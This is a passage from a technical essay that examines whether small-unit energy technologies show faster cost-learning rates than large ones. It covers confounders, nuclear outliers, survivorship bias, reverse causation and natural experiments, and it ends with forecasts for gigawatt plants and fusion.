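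With the same assumed sizes, the slope within sectors is about 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.5. It adds only about 0.4 to the overall slope because sizes vary less within sectors than across them. Other plausible sizes give estimates between 1.0 and 1.3, and their intervals also include zero. Sweerts and colleagues put their own fits for each sector in a supplement, and the article itself doesn't give the slopes.

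Adjusting for sector can also lead to underestimating the effect of unit size. Sizes vary less within a sector than across sectors, so errors in measuring them shrink the estimated slope more. With a typical error of one order of magnitude, the estimated slope within sectors would be only about 70% of the true one, so an estimate of 1.0 would correspond to a true effect of about 1.4. And if small size is what gets a product into the consumer market, sector is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the real benefit of small size.

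Within a sector, one or two technologies can determine the slope. In storage, lithium-ion batteries for electronic devices have the highest learning rate (30%) and pumped hydroelectric storage has the lowest (−2%). Their unit sizes differ by about eight orders of magnitude. Without these two, the average for storage would still be 14%, but most of the variation would be gone, so a slope fitted to this sector depends largely on them.

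A much larger data set shows a similar pattern for the speed of adoption, which is related to cost decline but distinct from it. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted S-shaped growth curves to national records for 112 technologies. Smaller and cheaper technologies spread faster overall, but granularity was not associated with speed among technologies adopted mainly by firms.

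In the same analysis, technologies adopted by individuals spread fastest, but after adjusting for granularity they spread more slowly than those adopted by firms. This result favours small size, because consumer goods may owe much of their speed to being small and cheap. If learning rates behave the same way, part of the apparent effect of sector is due to size, and small size may help mainly in consumer markets.

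### Age

Learning rates may also fall as technologies mature. If large technologies are generally older, age will exaggerate the advantage of small ones. Coal plants and dams are much older than solar modules, but refrigerators and washing machines are also more than a century old, so small technologies are not always newer.

Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between learning rate and cumulative capacity. This seems to count against age as an explanation, because a factor unrelated to the learning rate cannot explain why unit size is related to it. If capacity had no correlation with the learning rate but a correlation of 0.5 with unit size, adjusting for capacity would steepen the slope of learning rate on unit size from 1.6 to about 2.1 points per tenfold change in size.

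Capacity is a poor measure of maturity, which weakens this test. Small units go through many more doublings than large ones to reach the same capacity, and that capacity may saturate one market but be only a small share of another. A better test would use the number of doublings since the first unit, or the share of the eventual market already reached.

As a technology matures, its cost can fall more slowly because the components whose costs fall fastest become a smaller part of the total. Ouassou and colleagues describe a model of one type of electrolyser in which the bipolar plates, which separate neighbouring cells, have a learning rate of 18%. The plates make up 51% of the cell's initial cost, but only 24% after production has grown a thousandfold. If the other parts share a single learning rate, these figures imply that it is about 8%, and that the learning rate of the whole cell falls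 from about 13% to 10% over the same thousandfold growth. On the *Joule* line, the same fall in learning rate corresponds to a 60-fold increase in unit size.

Stage of development can affect a technology's learning rate far more than unit size is predicted to, so the choice of years matters. The three periods in Healey's coal data give learning rates of 25%, −15% and −65% per doubling of capacity, while the *Joule* line predicts a difference of only about 10 points between a one-kilowatt device and a one-gigawatt plant.

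The costs of very young technologies may rise before they fall. A paper in the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) notes that the early costs of environmental equipment for power plants depart substantially from the straight line that Wright's law predicts. If records for power-plant equipment begin with the first installations but records for appliances begin years after launch, the data will show this early rise only for the large technologies, which would again exaggerate the advantage of small size.

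Greene and colleagues found that newer technologies spread faster, even after adjusting for granularity. The median technology in their analysis took 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. On their fitted trend, one commercialised 50 years later would take about 17 years. They suggest globalisation, increased trade and knowledge spillovers between countries as possible reasons. If these also speed up cost decline, and if small technologies are newer on average, some of the faster cost decline attributed to small size is due to the period instead. Researchers would have to compare small and large technologies of the same age to separate the two effects.

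### Subsidies and regulation

A subsidy that only increases sales should not change the learning rate. Cumulative production doubles sooner, but cost should still fall by the same percentage with each doubling. Subsidies can affect the measured rate, however, because other influences on cost, such as wages, site quality and safety rules, change over time regardless of production.

Suppose that two technologies both have a true learning rate of 10%, and that other influences add 1% a year to the cost of each. In Healey's data, hydropower capacity took about 20 years to double between 1971 and 1997, while Danish wind capacity doubled about every two years between 1981 and 2000. At those speeds, the measured rate would be about 8% for wind and −10% for hydropower. (Hydropower's actual rate in the data is 7%, so its costs did not follow this example.)

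Feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a fixed price for renewable electricity, have mainly supported wind and solar power. They shorten the time between doublings, so costs that rise every year increase less per doubling and the measured learning rate is higher. This biases the comparison in favour of small units. But if small units would have spread quickly without support, rapid growth is partly a mediator, and that part of its effect on the learning rate is a real advantage of small size.

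Governments also pay for research, and a simple learning curve credits the results to production. Ouassou and colleagues describe a two-factor curve that separates the two:

C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b) × (y/y₀)^(−a)

Here x is cumulative production and y is research spending, while b and a set how strongly each reduces cost. Suppose doubling either one cuts cost by 10%. The simple curve then shows a learning rate of 19% if research spending doubles every time production doubles, and 10% if research spending stays constant.

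Differences in research funding could therefore create or hide a gap as large as the one between small and large technologies. Wilson and colleagues note that public innovation efforts have historically favoured centralised energy supply. To the extent that this money reduced costs, it helped large technologies and made small size look less beneficial than it is. But Ouassou and colleagues attribute much of solar power's past improvement to advances in semiconductor electronics, and a count of solar research spending would not include the research behind those advances.

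Regulation can speed up or slow down cost decline. According to Wilson and colleagues, efficiency standards speed up learning in appliances, which are small. Rules for large plants more often add equipment and cost. Ouassou and colleagues cite a study that found a learning rate of 11%, plus or minus 6 points, for the investment cost of plants that make hydrogen from natural gas, and stricter environmental regulation was one reason the rate was not higher. Both kinds of rule would exaggerate the advantage of small units, and neither would make costs fall faster for a plant that was made smaller but still had to meet the same requirements.

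Large projects also get a different kind of support. Wilson and colleagues argue that high upfront costs and indivisible risks strengthen the case for governments to underwrite returns or protect market positions. A protected supplier has less reason to cut costs. In this account, large size attracts the protection, so protection is a mediator rather than a confounder.

The effect of public support on cost decline is hard to measure. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares changes in learning rates with American deployment programmes for eight technologies, including efficient lighting. All eight had federal or state support, so the study has no unsupported technologies for comparison. Testing whether subsidies confound the effect of unit size would require data on both small-unit and large-unit technologies,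 with and without support.

### Nuclear power as an outlier

Nuclear power combines very large units with some of the lowest learning rates on record, so it strongly influences any fitted line. Healey gives a learning rate of −76% for the United States, meaning that each doubling of capacity raised construction costs by 76%. The rate is −28% for France and +5.5% for the OECD as a whole. These figures are hard to reconcile, since the United States and France had more than half of the OECD's nuclear capacity.

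Between the first and last years of each series, the cost per kilowatt of reactors rose at similar rates, about 8.4% a year in the United States and 7.6% in France. But American capacity took about eight and a half years to double, while French capacity took a little over four. Much of the difference between the American learning rate of −76% and the French rate of −28% therefore reflects how fast the two countries built reactors.

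The cause of those rising costs is disputed. Healey's French figures come from a study by Arnulf Grubler, who called the programme a case of "negative learning by doing". The blogger goff, in *understanding learning curves*, instead takes negative rates as a sign of a problem with the learning-curve model. The similar yearly increases give this view some support, because they suggest that costs rose more with time than with production. An underlying learning rate of 10% would fit the US data only if other factors had raised construction costs by almost 10% a year for 26 years. Regulation alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase, but design changes and construction delays could have contributed.

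Whether a regression should include nuclear power depends on whether reactors' safety costs result from their size, which is disputed. If the public would demand equally costly safety measures for reactors of any size, regulation is a confounder, and including nuclear power exaggerates the effect of size. But if large reactors are harder to make safe because they are large, the extra cost is part of that effect, and a regression without nuclear power understates it.

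The table below shows how much nuclear power affects the results when the 16 series in Healey's tables are refitted. It uses ordinary learning rates per doubling of capacity and measures each technology's unit size as the geometric mean of its first and last unit sizes.

| Series included | Number of series | Points lost per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
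| Without American nuclear | 15 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Without any nuclear | 13 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| Without nuclear or flue gas desulphurisation | 12 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| Also without solar | 10 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Leaving out nuclear power cuts the slope by more than half but hardly changes R², so a stable R² does not show that a result is robust. The choice of nuclear series affects the slope almost as much as whether to include one. The slope is 2.4 points if the only nuclear series is the OECD one, 3.8 if it is the French one and 5.6 if it is the American one.

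The slope without nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation is 1.7, close to the 1.6 in the *Joule* data, where nuclear power has a positive learning rate. The agreement is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the 12 series runs from about −0.6 to 4.0. If Sweerts and colleagues had used a learning rate of −76% for nuclear power, their slope would have been about 2.6. A reasonable estimate for technologies without nuclear power's history is therefore between one and two points per tenfold change in size, before any adjustment for sector.

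In these data, the evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from solar power at one end and nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation at the other. The last row of the table leaves these out, and the ten remaining series show almost no relationship, even though they run from heat pumps of about 13 kilowatts to natural gas liquefaction plants of over 200 megawatts. However, removing the points at both ends that most support a trend weakens almost any real trend, and solar power is a legitimate example of a small technology.

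### Failures that leave no learning curve

All these comparisons leave out technologies that disappeared before they had a measurable learning rate. If failure depends on both unit size and learning rate, the two can be related among the survivors even if they were unrelated among all the technologies launched.

Suppose companies launch 30 small and 30 large technologies, with the same mix of true learning rates in both groups. The small ones must become cheaper to keep their customers, while governments keep all the large ones going regardless of cost.

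| True learning rate | Small, launched | Small, surviving | Large, launched | Large, surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average rate | 10% | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |

Size has no effect on learning in this example, yet the surviving small technologies have an average learning rate almost 7 points higher than the large ones. If the two groups differ in size by six orders of magnitude, the apparent slope is 1.1 points per tenfold change in size, about 70% of the published figure.

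Selection can also hide a real effect. Now suppose that small technologies have true rates of cost decline of 0%, 10% and 20% in equal numbers, while large ones have −10%, 0% and 10%, so small size raises the average rate by 10 percentage points. All the small technologies survive because hobbyists and specialist customers keep buying them. Investors abandon any large technology with a rate below 10% because they cannot afford another expensive plant without clear progress. The survivors then average 10% in both groups, and the effect of size disappears from the data.

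If both groups need a learning rate of at least 10% to survive, the averages are 15% and 10%, and selection halves the measured effect. The direction of the bias depends on which group loses more technologies with low learning rates. Nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation survived with negative rates because of policy support, which fits the first example. Nobody knows how many other large technologies ended after one or two demonstration plants, as in the second.

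The *Joule* data may show selection among small technologies. The 18 technologies that use energy have an average learning rate of 20% with a wide spread, but none has a rate below 6%. Technologies with lower rates may have failed and so be missing from the data, but their absence could also be due to chance. If the rates followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 18 fell below 6%.

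Adding about 10 failed one-kilowatt devices with a learning rate of zero to the *Joule* data would halve the slope, and adding about 30 would eliminate it. Thirty is a large number compared with the 41 technologies in the sample, but small compared with all the household devices that have ever failed. Adding failed large technologies with poor learning rates would steepen the slope again.

The best-known recent database of historical technologies, the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), does not supply the missing failures. It contains yearly adoption levels for a wide range of technologies, both worldwide and by country. Greene and colleagues, who used an expanded version to study adoption speed, acknowledge that it favours successful technologies because it depends on publicly available adoption data. The data set also lacks costs, so researchers would need to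 find a separate cost history for each technology.

Greene and colleagues then removed many of the remaining disappointing cases. They started with 5,990 national series and kept 1,750 (their methods section gives 1,555), requiring a close fit to an S-shaped curve and excluding series whose fitted curve sloped downwards. These rules are sensible for measuring how fast successful technologies spread, but they would probably exclude a device that sold well for five years and then vanished.

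The excluded series may still be useful, because a technology can succeed in one country and stall in another, and a database organised by country could contain both outcomes. Researchers could check whether small technologies stall more or less often than large ones before they compare the speed of the successes. This would test whether survival depends on size, although it would miss products that failed everywhere.

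Small technologies that stalled are easy to find. Rooftop wind turbines for houses and household boilers that generate electricity with a Stirling engine are small enough for factory production, but neither became a mass-market product. Small size therefore does not guarantee success. However, a product can fail while its cost is falling, for instance if a competitor gets cheaper even faster, so these failures are not evidence that the costs of small technologies fall slowly.

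A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as a list of funded research programmes, and include every technology on it, even those that never reached the market. Wilson and colleagues used one possible source for a different purpose when they compared the social returns on 15 research programmes of the US Department of Energy. Their chart could not show every failure, because a programme with no benefit cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale.

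Even with a complete list, the learning rates of failed technologies would be very uncertain. If each cost figure has a random error of 10% and an analyst calculates the learning rate from the first and last figures, the margin of error for a technology with a true rate of 10% is about 13 percentage points after two doublings but less than 3 after ten. Including failures would require a method that accounts for this uncertainty and for the chance that a technology survives long enough to be measured.

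## Reverse causation, time series and natural experiments

Every learning rate in these comparisons comes from a curve of cost against output, and part of its slope may be due to reverse causation. If that part differs between small and large technologies, unit size will seem to affect learning even when it doesn't.

### How falling costs imitate learning

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, reduced the problem to two equations. Let p be the rate at which cost falls each year and g the rate at which output grows. Cost falls for two reasons:

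p = h + bg

Here b is the true learning exponent in Wright's law. Outside progress, h, covers every cost reduction that does not come from the industry's own accumulated output, such as research or inventions made elsewhere. Output also grows for two reasons:

g = z + ep

Outside demand growth, z, is the growth that would occur at a constant price, for instance because incomes rise. The demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Nordhaus assumes that price moves in proportion to cost and that all these rates are constant, so cumulative output also grows at g. Solving the two equations gives

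p = (h + bz) / (1 − eb) and g = (z + eh) / (1 − eb)

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales finds a slope of p/g, so

measured exponent = (h + bz) / (z + eh)

This equals b if there is no outside progress. Otherwise it is a weighted average of b, with weight z, and 1/e, with weight eh. The 1/e term depends on how buyers respond to price, not on learning. If z is zero, the "learning curve" is the demand curve, and an elasticity of 2 produces an apparent learning rate of 29% whatever the true rate is. The measured rate is too high whenever b is less than 1/e. This holds in any steady case, because otherwise each fall in cost would raise sales enough to cause an even bigger fall.

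The table works through two technologies with no learning at all and a demand elasticity of 1.

| | Fast-changing technology | Slow-changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| True learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Outside progress (h) | 10% a year | 1% a year |
| Outside demand growth (z) | 20% a year | 5% a year |
| Output growth (g) | 30% a year | 6% a year |
| Measured exponent | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Apparent learning rate | 21% | 11% |

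In Dahlgren's survey, small technologies averaged 20.5% and large ones 10.8%. This difference, usually attributed to unit size, can therefore appear even when production has no effect on cost.

This result requires a tenfold difference in outside progress, which is a lot to assume, but a milder version requires a much smaller difference. Suppose every technology has a true learning rate of 10%, an elasticity of 1 and outside demand growth of 10% a year. Outside progress of 2.2% a year for the kilowatt devices and −0.2% for the gigawatt plants would then fully reproduce the line fitted to the *Joule* data, which runs from 19% at a kilowatt to 9% at a gigawatt. A gap of that size seems entirely possible.

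### Which differences would favour small units

Reverse causation cannot create a link between unit size and learning if outside progress (h), outside demand growth (z) and the elasticity (e) are the same for technologies of every size. In that case, it pulls every measured exponent towards 1/e by the same proportion, so any real effect of size looks smaller than it is. For example, if h is 3% a year, z is 10% a year and e is 1, the measured difference in exponents between small and large technologies is 77% of the true difference.

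If the three rates vary with size, the direction of the bias depends on which one varies. A higher e lowers the measured learning rate, because the same outside progress is spread over more output. This may well apply to small products, since a household can put off buying an air conditioner more easily than a country can put off building power stations. Faster outside growth in demand also lowers the measured rate, as long as outside progress is positive. If outside influences raise costs instead, faster growth raises the measured rate, so subsidies could bias the comparison towards small units. The bias therefore favours small units mainly if they get more outside progress.

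Small products probably benefit more than large ones from technical progress made outside their own industry. Solar cells benefited from semiconductor research, and better factory machinery helps products made on a production line more than those assembled on site. Whether this is a confounder depends on why the product is made in a factory. If the reason is its small size, the gains from better machinery are part of the effect of small size. A forecaster would then be right to expect small products to become cheaper, but a government that bought more of them to speed up the decline would achieve less than it hoped, because the outside progress does not depend on its purchases.

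### Why time series seldom settle it

Putting both cumulative output and time into one regression doesn't separate their effects under steady growth, because the two variables then carry the same information, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative output grows by 36% a year and cost falls by 12% a year. All three explanations in the table fit that history perfectly, but they imply different changes in cost when growth slows.

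| True learning rate | Outside progress | Cost decline at 36% growth | Cost decline at 18% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0% a year | 12% a year | 6% a year |
| 11% | 6% a year | 12% a year | 9% a year |
| 0% | 12% a year | 12% a year | 12% a year |

Nordhaus shows how much a time trend can change the estimated learning rate, using data on productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gives an exponent of 0.278, a learning rate of about 18%. Adding a time trend raises the exponent to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with every doubling of cumulative output. The reported margins of error can't be relied on, because the deviations from the simple learning curve have a correlation of 0.89 from one year to the next. By the usual approximation, standard errors that ignore such a correlation are about four times too small.

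He then repeated the exercise for 34 industry groups. Without a time trend, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The estimates with and without a trend had a correlation of 0.009, so an industry's result in one regression did almost nothing to predict its result in the other. The groups are broad industries rather than single products, and for the business sector he estimated output before 1929 by assuming constant growth, which makes cumulative output more closely correlated with time. The results are stronger evidence that the method is fragile than that learning is weak.

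Forecasting tests have found little difference between the two explanations. In their 2013 test of six laws on 62 technologies, Béla Nagy, Trancik and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best but Moore's law was "not far behind", as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors directly and finds that when one law's forecasts are too high or too low, the other's are usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. Wright's law does only slightly better overall, and its lead at the longest horizons is based on few forecasts.

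Steady growth would produce a near-tie like this, so the result is not evidence that production and time matter equally. Production and time could also both affect costs, since the two laws are not necessarily incompatible. McNerney and colleagues make this point and call for research into causes as well as comparisons of predictions.

According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as workers gain experience and get better tools. A 40-year cost curve for solar modules also includes the effects of new cell designs, new materials and research in other industries. Good evidence that practice lowers the cost of making one aircraft design therefore does not show that practice caused the whole fall in the cost of solar power.

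Funk and Magee found improvement before commercial production began, which is the clearest case of outside progress. A broad definition of experience would include laboratory prototypes, but sales data omit them. A learning curve that begins with the first sale would attribute any later progress of the same kind to production. One of Funk and Magee's mechanisms, making features smaller, mainly helps small devices. That kind of association between size and h would mislead a comparison across technologies.

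### American war production

A natural experiment can separate these effects when an outside event changes output for reasons unrelated to cost. An army at war orders aircraft because it needs them, not because they have become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War as such an experiment in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. Earlier work on the period had relied on small data sets about specific products, and they assembled a much larger collection, including several original data sets.

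Even with independent demand (e = 0), the measured exponent in Nordhaus's formula is b + h/z, which is too high whenever there is outside progress. The war also helps with this problem, because output rose and then fell. INET Oxford, the economics institute where two of the researchers worked, describes this as a rare setting in which output, cumulative output and time are distinct enough to estimate the effect of each precisely.

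A hypothetical factory shows why the fall in output matters. In an early year, its cumulative output grows from 100 to 1,600 units, which is four doublings. In a late year, as orders fall, it grows from 10,000 to 11,000, about a seventh of a doubling. With a learning rate of 20% and no outside progress, unit cost falls by 59% in the early year and 3% in the late one. If cost depends only on time, it falls by the same percentage in both years. If it depends on the current rate of production, it should rise as orders fall.

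Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs to experience and to a time trend in "roughly similar proportions" (*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, journal version, 2022). If experience accounted for half the fall in costs of a technology with an apparent learning rate of 20%, its true rate would be about 11%.

This is probably the best evidence that production itself lowers cost across many products, and it supports subsidies that work by increasing demand. But the even split may not carry over to peacetime. A few years of war leave little time for slow research to lower costs, and factories under pressure to meet orders may adopt better methods that they would otherwise have ignored. The result also doesn't show which products' costs fell fastest with experience. American war production ranged from cartridges to warships, so the same approach could compare the effect of experience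 on small and large items, if enough of the large ones had long production runs.

### Solar subsidies

Solar subsidies raised demand at different times in different countries and alongside many other changes, so Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, built a model of competition among 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of the world's conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. He estimated how buyers in four regions responded to prices and subsidies, inferred each firm's costs from its market share, and estimated how much profit firms had to expect before they invested in more efficient panels. He then ran the model without subsidies.

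Removing the subsidies cuts sales over the period by 51% if costs are held at their actual levels. If firms can also respond by investing less, sales fall by 78%, and the price falls only about a third as much as it does with subsidies. On these figures, demand caused most of the cost decline.

The second result depends on an extrapolation that Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative". His model explains only one kind of progress, increases in efficiency (the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity), which account for 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. He assumes subsidies had the same proportional effect on all the other kinds. If he counts only the efficiency gains, allowing firms to respond raises the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies by 4%. With the extrapolation, it raises them by 116% to 139%. Most of the evidence for a strong effect on cost therefore comes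 from the assumption.

His regressions also show how easily a shared trend can be mistaken for a cause. In the simplest one, a 1% improvement in efficiency is associated with a 5.4% lower production cost. Adjusting for the price of purified silicon, the main raw material, reduces this to 0.9%, and removing changes common to all firms reduces it to 0.2%. The last adjustment is impossible for industry-wide learning curves, because they use one cost figure per year instead of data on separate firms.

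Firms in the model invest in research and equipment based on expected sales rather than past output. Demand therefore lowers cost through investment instead of practice. A subsidy could lower cost through either mechanism, but a theory that small units learn faster because workers repeat the task more often holds only if practice itself lowers cost.

Gerarden's main specification gives realistic values for the demand elasticity e, about 2.5 in Germany and between 1.3 and 1.5 in the other regions. If sales grew only because prices fell, an elasticity of 1.4 would by itself produce an apparent learning rate of 39%. Glenk and colleagues found about the same rate for solar modules from 2008 to 2019. The match may be a coincidence, because growth in those years was very uneven and subsidies did shift demand. Still, the demand curve alone can be steep enough to look like very fast learning.

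### Wind turbines

Covert and Sweeney (2022), in *Winds of Change*, studied nearly every maker of onshore wind turbines from 2000 to 2019. Turbine prices are mostly secret, so they inferred them from the models wind farms chose. They calculated how much power each available model would have produced at each site. If a farm passed over a more productive model, that model was probably more expensive. They then estimated relative costs by making assumptions about how firms set prices.

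To deal with reverse causation, they predicted each firm's experience from changes in total demand in each country and from buyers' preference for local manufacturers. For example, a Danish firm gains experience when Denmark builds more wind farms, whether or not its turbines have become cheaper. This works only if changes in national demand are unrelated to unobserved influences on the firms' costs. The comparison also removes whatever affected all turbines in a given year, including much of the outside progress in Nordhaus's argument.

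Doubling experience lowers costs by 14% to 29% in their main estimates, though the introduction to their March 2022 draft gives 25% to 33%. The estimate depends heavily on the unit used to measure experience. With the same cost data, one specification gives 29% when experience is measured in volume of turbines, 34% in megawatts and 41% in number of turbines.

Almost all of this learning is specific to one turbine model. Experience making a model counts over a hundred times as much towards lowering its cost as experience making the firm's other models. A new 100-metre turbine therefore costs almost six times as much to make as a 90-metre one in its tenth year of production, though its maximum output is only 24% higher. After six years of sales, the cost gap narrows to 11%. Half the models stay on the market for six years or less, so manufacturers repeatedly face the high initial costs of a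 new model.

This may help explain why the cost of wind power falls slowly for the industry as a whole, with worldwide learning rates of 2% to 8% in the newer studies that Samadi reviewed. Rotor diameters have more than doubled since 2000, and manufacturers lose much of the experience gained on one model when they move to a larger one. Small spillovers from the rest of the industry still add up because its output is so large. The starting cost of new models, adjusted for size, fell by roughly 40% every four years. If these restarts are what slows learning, an industry could learn faster by keeping its design fixed for longer, even if its turbines were large.

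Building a wind farm is different from making its turbines. Anderson, Leslie and Wolak examined the cost of American wind projects from 2001 to 2015, separating the effect of experience from those of input prices, economies of scale and outside technical change. Firms' costs fell as they gained experience, but this benefit faded quickly with time and distance, and the researchers found no sign that firms learned from each other's projects. This supports the idea that learning is weak in on-site work, although small rooftop installations also need site work and might have the same problem.

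### Memory chips

Chipmakers replace their products even more regularly. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of computer memory chips between 1974 and 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20%. Firms learned three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip another firm made, and they learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. As in the wind study, Irwin and Klenow had no direct cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and quantities. Covert and Sweeney caution that the assumptions Irwin and Klenow made about how firms choose output may not fit most modern models of competition.

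Later work on the same industry complicates the estimate. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds weaker learning once the model accounts for firms making several kinds of chip, and stronger learning early in a product's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising the share of usable chips rather than to volume itself. If engineers' effort drives the decline, a factory that doubled output without that effort would not get the full saving.

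Spillovers also affect how a learning curve should measure experience. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, with more recent data, find substantial learning across borders, probably because customers and suppliers carry knowledge between chipmakers. World output is a reasonable measure of experience when knowledge spreads this way, but a poor one when firms learn only from their own production. In that second case, if world output quadruples while the number of equal-sized firms doubles, each firm's experience only doubles, and a true learning rate of 20% appears as about 11% when measured against world output.

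### Testing whether size changes learning

These studies estimate b, the effect of production on cost, but none of them tests the claim that b gets smaller as units get larger. Covert and Sweeney, for example, fit a single learning exponent to turbines of every size.

A rough comparison across the studies gives the claim little support. A memory chip draws roughly a watt, and a wind turbine produces a few megawatts. The *Joule* line implies that this difference of six orders of magnitude should lower the learning rate by about 10 percentage points. But the estimates are 20% for chips and 14% to 29% for turbines, and Covert and Sweeney describe their turbine estimates as similar to an earlier result for aircraft, which are larger still. A comparison of two or three industries, with different methods and wide ranges, cannot rule out a real difference. But the similarity suggests that products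 of very different sizes may have similar learning rates while the design stays fixed, and that the gap between whole industries comes from redesign, site work and outside progress.

A proper test would let the learning exponent vary with size:

C ∝ x^−(b + k log S) × e^(−ht)

Here x is cumulative output, S is unit size and k is the change in the exponent for each tenfold increase in size. The claim is that k is negative. To estimate k, researchers need demand shocks that change the output of small and large products for reasons unrelated to their costs. They should also allow outside progress, h, to differ by size.

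Even that would only show whether large products have lower learning rates, not whether size is the reason, so the products compared should do the same job. Inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current for the grid, are a promising case. Some handle about 300 watts from a single panel, and others handle about 3 megawatts from part of a solar park. Both contain power electronics, and subsidies for rooftops and for parks have changed at different times. The *Joule* line predicts a learning rate about 6 percentage points higher for the small inverters.

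The number of products needed depends on how much their sizes differ. With ten doublings of data and a 10% random error in each cost figure, the margin of error for one learning rate is just under 3 percentage points. Detecting an effect as large as the published one would then take about 14 pairs of products that differ tenfold in size, or about four pairs that differ a hundredfold. One pair of inverters could in principle be enough, but any other difference between the two would distort the result, so using several kinds of product would be much safer. Using only the changes in output that subsidies caused would also widen the margins of error.

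A stronger test would use unit sizes set by something outside the industry. For example, a subsidy that applies only below a certain capacity gives manufacturers a reason to make smaller machines, regardless of how fast they expect to learn. Researchers could compare cost declines before and after such a rule, and with those in countries that had no limit. They would have to check that manufacturers designed smaller machines rather than just restricting the output of large ones.

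### When progress changes the size of the unit

Falling costs can also change unit size directly. Early computers filled rooms, so small size cannot explain their initial improvement. Better components later made it possible to put one on a desk and then in a pocket. Swiss heat pumps also shrank as the technology developed.

If the published comparisons rely on recent unit sizes, this path could account for much of the correlation. Suppose unit size has no effect on learning, but every tenfold fall in cost lets designers make the unit ten times smaller. After 20 doublings, the units of a technology with a 20% learning rate would have shrunk about ten times more than those of a technology with a 10% rate. With the spread of sizes and learning rates in the *Joule* data, this alone would produce a slope of about 1.2 percentage points per tenfold change in size, compared with the published 1.6.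 If units shrank half as much (on a logarithmic scale), the slope would be about 0.6.

Progress can also make units bigger. A wind turbine's power rises with the square of its rotor's radius, but the material it needs rises with the cube, so simply enlarging an old design raises the cost per megawatt. Covert and Sweeney explain that firms need better designs or materials before larger turbines become profitable. Using today's turbine size therefore makes a technology that improved look larger than it was when it started, which would hide an advantage of small units rather than create a false one. Recording each technology's unit size at its first commercial sale would remove both distortions, because later progress cannot have affected that size.

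## Predicting the learning rate of technologies not yet built

The size of a technology's first commercial units is the only size a forecaster can know in advance. It may be a useful predictor even if nobody understands why small technologies have higher learning rates, as long as the new technology resembles the ones researchers have already measured. But if appliances got cheap because many firms competed to sell them, the cost of a small device with only three buyers will probably fall more slowly than its size predicts. The same probably applies to a large machine that engineers divide into small ones just to reduce unit size.

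### What unit size predicts for a one-gigawatt plant

The line fitted to the *Joule* data gives a one-gigawatt plant a learning rate of about 9%. That estimate could be wrong because the line is in the wrong place, or because this particular plant lies far from it. A 95% prediction interval allows for both:

estimate ± 2.02 × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/Q)

Here s is the scatter around the line (8.4 points) and n is the number of technologies (41). The distance d between the plant's size and the average size in the sample is about four orders of magnitude, and Q, the sum of the squared distances of all 41 sizes from that average, is about 314. The forecast interval runs from roughly −8% to 27%, which covers most of the range of learning rates in the sample (−2% to 39%).

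Almost all of this width comes from the 1 under the root, which represents the scatter of individual technologies. A bigger sample would shrink the other two terms but not the 1. The interval for the average learning rate of all one-gigawatt technologies omits the 1 and is only about 5% to 14%.

Ten doublings take a technology from one plant to about a thousand. At a learning rate of −8%, the latest plant costs 2.2 times as much as the first. At 9% it costs a little under 40% as much, and at 27% only 4% as much. Costs at the two ends of the interval differ fiftyfold.

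A forecaster who ignored unit size and guessed the sample average of 15.5% would have an interval of about −4% to 35%. Knowing the size lowers the central estimate by 6 points but narrows the interval by only about a tenth.

Unit size is more useful for ranking technologies by learning rate than for predicting the rate of each one. If the line fitted in the *Joule* paper holds, a one-kilowatt device has about a 78% chance of a higher learning rate than a one-gigawatt plant. The chance is about 65% for a 5-kilowatt device compared with a 5-megawatt one. These odds could be good enough for a fund that invests in many technologies, but they are a weak basis for a large investment in one.

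The interval may be too wide, because some of the scatter comes from errors in the published rates. If measurement error accounted for half of the variance around the line, the interval for the true rate would be about −4% to 22%. The interval may also be too narrow, because all 41 technologies sold for long enough to yield a learning rate, and a new one may not. Sweerts and colleagues, who raised the idea of inferring learning rates from physical characteristics, did not think their own data were ready for that use.

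### Fusion power plants

Fusion plants would generate electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join. Nobody has built one, so they have no cost history. In *Nature Energy*, Tang, Noll, Panda and Schmidt (2026) predicted that the plants' learning rate would be 2% to 8%, while earlier cost projections had assumed 8% to 20%. Lingxi Tang, a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, told Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology that the paper was the first to provide an "evidence-backed range".

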